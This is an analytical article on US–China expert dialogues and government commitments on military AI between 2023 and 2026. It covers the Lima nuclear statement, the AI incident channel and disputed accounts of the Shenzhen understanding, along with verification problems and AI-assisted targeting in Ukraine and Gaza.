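Meanwhile, the Brookings and CISS teams turned to crises that AI might cause. In the main paper, Sisson divides such a crisis into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. The crisis may begin with a technical failure, such as an error in the model or a distorted signal, or with a government's decision to disrupt or destroy something. The other country sees only the action and its effects. If it responds with AI-enabled systems, those may fail as well, and the cycle can start again.

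Governments can't regulate every possible cause at once, so Sisson looks for a way to rank them. The usual method is to multiply an event's probability by its seriousness. In an invented example, one kind of failure would kill 10,000 people and has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, while another would kill 100 and has a 20% chance. The expected deaths are 10 and 20 a year, so the smaller failure deserves attention first. If the chance of the larger one is instead 1%, its expected deaths rise to 100 a year and the order reverses. Sisson says there is no accepted way to estimate such probabilities for military AI.

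As alternatives, she suggests that governments could count the plausible scenarios in which each type of system causes a crisis, or start with the systems closest to deployment. Sun considers the second option the most practical but warns that an immature technology may advance suddenly, so he would keep watching the other systems too.

In their replies, Kahl and Xiao Qian disagree about what has to come first. Xiao calls rebuilding basic trust "the only viable path forward". Kahl proposes steps that would make sense even between rivals who distrust each other, such as announcing military exercises that involve AI, exchanging testing principles without sharing code, and protecting crisis calls against faked voices. Kahl's argument is stronger. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear arsenals at the height of the Cold War, when they hardly trusted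 each other. Small steps that work may also begin to build trust.

In September 2026 the talks produced more specific proposals. Sisson and Jiang Tianjiao, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, published a pair of papers as Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. In Reuters' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Baptista and Chen (2026) summarised what each of them wanted.

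| | Sisson | Jiang |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | | AI may not decide on its own to use them |
| Cyberattacks on nuclear command systems | Only humans may start an AI-enabled attack | AI may not attack on its own |
| Civilian infrastructure | Only humans may start an AI-enabled attack on strategically important systems | Protection for energy, finance and healthcare |
| Communication and terms | | A military hotline for AI incidents, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control" |

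Nuclear command systems carry warnings to leaders and orders to forces. If an AI agent broke into one by mistake, the country under attack might have only minutes to decide whether its rival was preparing a first strike. Sisson's rule would at least make such accidental intrusions less likely.

However, the rule as reported would still let a human order the same attack. Kahl had gone further in his reply to Sisson's earlier paper, proposing that neither side use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command systems at all. Sisson's version is easier for a military to accept because the military gives up less. It is also harder to check, because the victim of a cyberattack can sometimes work out who was responsible but can hardly tell whether a person or a program gave the order. Under Kahl's rule, any AI-enabled intrusion would be a violation, although the victim would still have to show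 that the attacker had used AI.

Jiang's hotline is meant for cases where one country's defensive AI reacts to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the reaction for an attack and retaliates before anyone understands what happened. An officer could call to say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Saying that it is still under investigation may be the most useful, since a government often won't know the cause in the first hour and may damage its credibility by guessing.

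Jiang's proposed hotline has two weaknesses. Baptista and Chen cite experts who doubt that Chinese officers would answer, given their conduct in earlier crises. The exercise with the dead pilot suggests that even if a rival answered, it might not believe the caller. A hotline would work better alongside accident rules of the kind the Thailand group discussed, because the caller could cite them.

Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals when Baptista and Chen wrote their report. Later that month, the two governments agreed to form a communication channel for AI incidents (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*).

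### Do unofficial talks make a difference?

The obvious objection to all this work is that the people doing it cannot commit anyone to anything. Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings and once worked on China policy in government, said on the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that he had heard such scepticism both in office and since. The scepticism is about Track II talks in general, not Fu and Allen's essay in particular.

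His guest R. David Edelman, another former official who takes part in the talks, agreed but argued that this was the point of them. He said experts can explore ideas because governments keep "total deniability" and may take some of the results or none. He added that officials don't have time for hundred-hour discussions. According to China-US Focus, Richard Weitz of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, went further in June 2024. He expected talks led by non-governmental groups to bring greater security benefits than official meetings because the two governments wanted such different things.

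Edelman explains how the talks can produce ideas, but those ideas matter only if they reach someone with power. How this happens on the American side is fairly clear. The US participants in the Thailand group met Pentagon officials before they left and planned to see them again afterwards, and the anonymous official described debriefing old colleagues "over a beer". That official could only hope the same happened on the Chinese side. CISS sends reports to government departments, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the officers who buy and use China's weapons read them.

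At the January 2025 webinar, five years into the talks, a journalist asked how the two countries' approaches to military AI were similar and how they differed. Nobody answered at first. Schneider then said that no one there could speak for either military, and that the United States had published its policies while the experts were still waiting for comparable public statements from China.

The nuclear principle is the best evidence that the talks had influence. The experts had agreed on it by early 2024, and Biden and Xi endorsed it that November. Kahl proudly described the endorsement as a result the talks had anticipated. The timing is consistent with influence but doesn't prove it, because the idea was already familiar at the Pentagon and among scholars by 2021. The talks may have mattered most by showing American officials that well-connected Chinese experts would accept the wording.

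One participant in the Thailand series made a similar claim about Biden and Xi's decision in November 2023 to start official talks on AI. The participant argued that officials would probably not have put such a complicated subject before their leaders if unofficial talks hadn't first made them comfortable with it. People who have spent years on a project have reason to think well of it, but the claim is modest and quite plausible, because proposing a new topic for a summit is less risky for an official if experts from both countries have already discussed it without quarrelling.

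## What the two governments agreed on military AI, 2023–2026

Between November 2023 and November 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to one sentence about nuclear weapons and to a channel for reporting AI incidents. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has also described an understanding about military decisions in general, which would be the broadest of the three commitments if Beijing confirmed it.

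### One meeting in Geneva and one sentence in Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, near San Francisco, on 15 November 2023. On AI, they agreed only that officials would meet to discuss the risks of advanced systems and how to make them safer. They did not pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads, though the South China Morning Post had reported that they would. They also restored high-level contact between their armed forces, much of which China had cut off in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

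The officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and the two delegations had different priorities. The Americans raised safety and China's misuse of AI, and had ruled out bargaining over export controls, which restrict China's access to advanced chips. The Chinese delegation, led by a Foreign Ministry official responsible for relations with North America, protested against those controls. The governments issued separate accounts and set no date for another round, and none took place under Biden.

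Even the word "risk" was ambiguous. Lonergan points out that China considers AI's effects on the Communist Party's security at home as well as on international security. A Chinese official worried about AI-generated dissent and an American worried about a faulty targeting system could both sincerely say they wanted to reduce AI risk.

Biden and Xi made a more precise commitment in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They added that their countries should develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner", which is too vague to rule anything out. Both governments published the nuclear commitment, so neither can easily deny having made it. But it included no procedure for carrying it out, and Biden left office two months later.

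Official talks on AI then lapsed until May 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi decided in Beijing to resume them.

### The incident channel

The Trump administration pursued the subject through its economic officials. Shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's offices in New York. According to Lonergan, the Americans proposed a dialogue through which the countries could notify each other of AI-related national security incidents. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, describes the exchanges as part of trade consultations.

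During the visit, the presidents agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel. Beijing did not comment immediately, as *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reported, but China's State Council confirmed the agreement the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical. The main difference is that the White House wrote "super intelligence", or "SI", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese government wrote "AI".

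CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese government kept using the old term. The difference in names is trivial in itself, but the mismatch is a reason for some caution when an American official is the only source for something Xi agreed to.

Neither announcement of the channel mentions weapons or defines an "incident". The word could cover a cyberattack by an AI agent, a model that escapes its developer's control or a drone that fires on the wrong ship. The announcements also leave open who will answer a message and how quickly. If the economic officials who negotiated the channel also run it, a warning about the drone might have to pass from one navy to a finance ministry and then to the other navy, which could easily take longer than the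 crisis lasts.

Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In the Chinese readout, Xi called for the two countries to work together to prevent the misuse of AI and keep it under human control.

### What Bessent reported from Shenzhen

On 10 November, Bessent said that the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the new dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two sides would share methods for testing AI models. Bessent also hoped that they would exchange practices for keeping AI subject to human judgment.

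Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. He described it in three ways, which AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
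- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

These are different commitments. If a president ordered an air campaign and left software to choose every target, the campaign would satisfy the version about launching operations, because a human launched it, but would break the version about "any military decisions", because the software alone would decide what to hit.

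A warship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles might also violate that broad version, unless an officer who can switch it off counts as "involved". The United States already has such guns, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons specifically allows them, so Washington probably did not mean to promise a human decision before every shot. The narrower versions are more plausible, but they depend on what counts as "major", which Bessent did not define.

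He also spoke of humans being "involved", which is weaker than the Lima statement's "human control". A junior officer who forwards a computer's recommendation is involved in the decision, even if nobody has checked the recommendation.

### Did Beijing confirm it?

No known Chinese statement confirms Bessent's wording. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), the Chinese account of the meeting, has one sentence on AI, in which Xi says the two countries should work together to guard against its safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xinhua does not present this as an agreement or mention military decisions.

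| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same commitment |
| Washington, September 2026 | An "SI" dialogue and a channel for "SI incidents" | An "AI" dialogue and a channel for "AI incidents" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI (Bessent) | AI should always remain under human control; no mention of military decisions |

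Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint statement in Shenzhen that day, which could also have put the understanding in writing. The statement, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but does not mention AI. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, noted that the declaration gave no time frame for the dialogue and contained no arms-control commitments.

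Bessent's account may still be accurate. It fits Xi's general call for human control, and China had already accepted the principle for nuclear weapons. Leaders also make spoken agreements that neither side writes down. But an unwritten understanding gives commanders no text to follow, and a government can abandon it by saying that the other side misunderstood. More than a week after the summit, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

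It is also unclear whether the dialogue has begun. The two governments had scheduled an exchange for November, but Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions no separate session on AI.

### How much did the unofficial talks contribute?

The experts stated their nuclear principle before Biden and Xi stated theirs, and some participants in unofficial talks believe the talks helped. But there is no known draft that passed from the experts to the negotiators, and no known testimony from an official outside the talks that they changed the government's position. Either would be better evidence that the talks influenced the two leaders.

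The American government hardly needed persuading about nuclear weapons. Its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decisions on nuclear use. The change in 2024 was China's agreement to a joint commitment. If the unofficial talks were decisive, they must have been decisive mainly in Beijing, where their influence is hardest to trace. The Chinese government may also have decided by itself to make a promise it had no intention of breaking, as an easy gesture towards a departing president.

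The case that the experts influenced the incident channel is weaker. Jiang Tianjiao's proposal for an AI hotline became public in September 2026, the same month the governments reached their agreement, although the experts had discussed crisis communication for longer. Hotlines are also an old idea, since Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963. Jiang wanted a line between the two militaries, whereas the governments announced a channel for unspecified incidents after talks between economic officials.

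Governments can also influence the experts. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covered a discussion Brookings hosted in October on the new official dialogue. By then the governments were setting the agenda and the experts were working out how to implement it. The unofficial talks probably made agreement easier, but there is little reason to think the governments would have failed to agree without them.

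### Military AI is no longer scarce

Allen's case for acting early depended on most AI-enabled weapons being immature and not yet in wide use. This was broadly true in 2020 of weapons that rely on machine learning, but less true of autonomous weapons in general. For example, Israel sold China the Harpy, a drone that hunts radars by itself, in the 1990s.

By 2026, the premise no longer held for software that helps to find and hit targets. In Ukraine, many small attack drones carry software that takes over for the last part of the flight. The pilot picks a target on the screen, and the drone follows it even if jamming cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, estimated in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At those rates, a unit would need fewer than two drones for each hit, instead of five to ten. An army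 under attack will not give up such software, which supports Allen's warning about waiting.

In Gaza, Israel used AI earlier in the process, to suggest whom to attack. The Israeli–Palestinian magazine +972 reported in April 2024 that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told the magazine that they sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that its analysts examined each target independently. If the officers' account is right, humans were "involved" in every decision, as Bessent's wording would require, but sometimes had very little time to catch a mistake.

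By the time of the 2026 war with Iran, the American military was also using AI in its targeting, through the Maven Smart System.

China's position is harder to establish because the PLA has not fought a major war since 1979. The best public evidence is its purchases. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts from 2023 and 2024. This count shows broad demand, but it omits secret purchases and gives a contract for a prototype the same weight as one for a finished system. The notices cannot show how many AI-enabled weapons Chinese units have or how well they work.

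Weapons that choose and attack human targets on their own still appear to be much rarer than software that advises or guides, so the two governments may still be able to agree on limits before such weapons are common. The only limit both have confirmed concerns something neither is known to have done, which is to hand nuclear launch decisions to AI.

### Would the commitments hold?

None of the steps since 2023 includes inspections or penalties. Lonergan accepts this and treats the September measures as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. She argues that they would not slow either country's AI work or change the balance of power between them.

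That is a good defence of the incident channel. If a Chinese drone malfunctions and Beijing sends a warning, Washington learns something useful without inspecting anything. Over the years, both governments can see whether warnings come and are honest. But the argument does little to defend the understanding that Bessent described two weeks after Lonergan's article appeared, because a promise to keep humans involved is a limit on conduct, and the other side has no obvious way of checking it.

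The channel also has to work in a crisis, and opening it would not guarantee that China answers. Carla Freeman, an American scholar of Chinese foreign policy, has pointed to unanswered calls on existing hotlines. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina.

Written messages might help. The Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963 was a teleprinter link, so a warning could arrive even if nobody wanted to talk. Regular use would help more, because officers who exchange notices about minor faults every month have less reason to treat a message as a political concession. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) similarly argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an AI crisis happens. Beijing might still stop replying when relations broke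 down, which is when a reply would matter most.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, has raised a different concern, that formal agreements may bind only the side that honours them. How serious this is depends on what a country gives up by keeping its promise. The United States loses almost nothing by promising that AI will not decide to use nuclear weapons, because that was already its policy. But it could lose a ship if it promised that a human would approve every defensive shot. The concern is therefore most serious for the limits that would most change how militaries fight. Governments could reduce the danger by exempting defence against incoming weapons, or by starting with procedures like Kahl's, which are useful even if the other side cheats.

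Chris McGuire, a former US technology policy official, doubts Beijing's motives and thinks its main aim is to avoid falling behind in AI. China's protests in Geneva about chip controls fit this view, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the chip dispute was still unresolved in November. If China offered safety promises in return for chips, the United States would be giving up the chips for promises it could not check.

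So far, there is no sign that China has received relief on chips in return for a commitment on military AI. Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". If his account is correct, China made a commitment without getting such relief. A country that wants to catch up can also want to avoid an accidental war. The United States also has mixed motives, since Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

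The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, has argued for extending the talks to conventional weapons. Nuclear launch decisions are extremely rare, while American and Chinese ships and aircraft meet regularly in the western Pacific and are likely to carry more AI each year. A crisis is therefore more likely to start with an accident between two drones than with a machine launching a nuclear missile, and the Lima statement does not cover how to handle such an accident. Bessent's wording would fill part of this gap if the governments put it in writing and defined a "major" action. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
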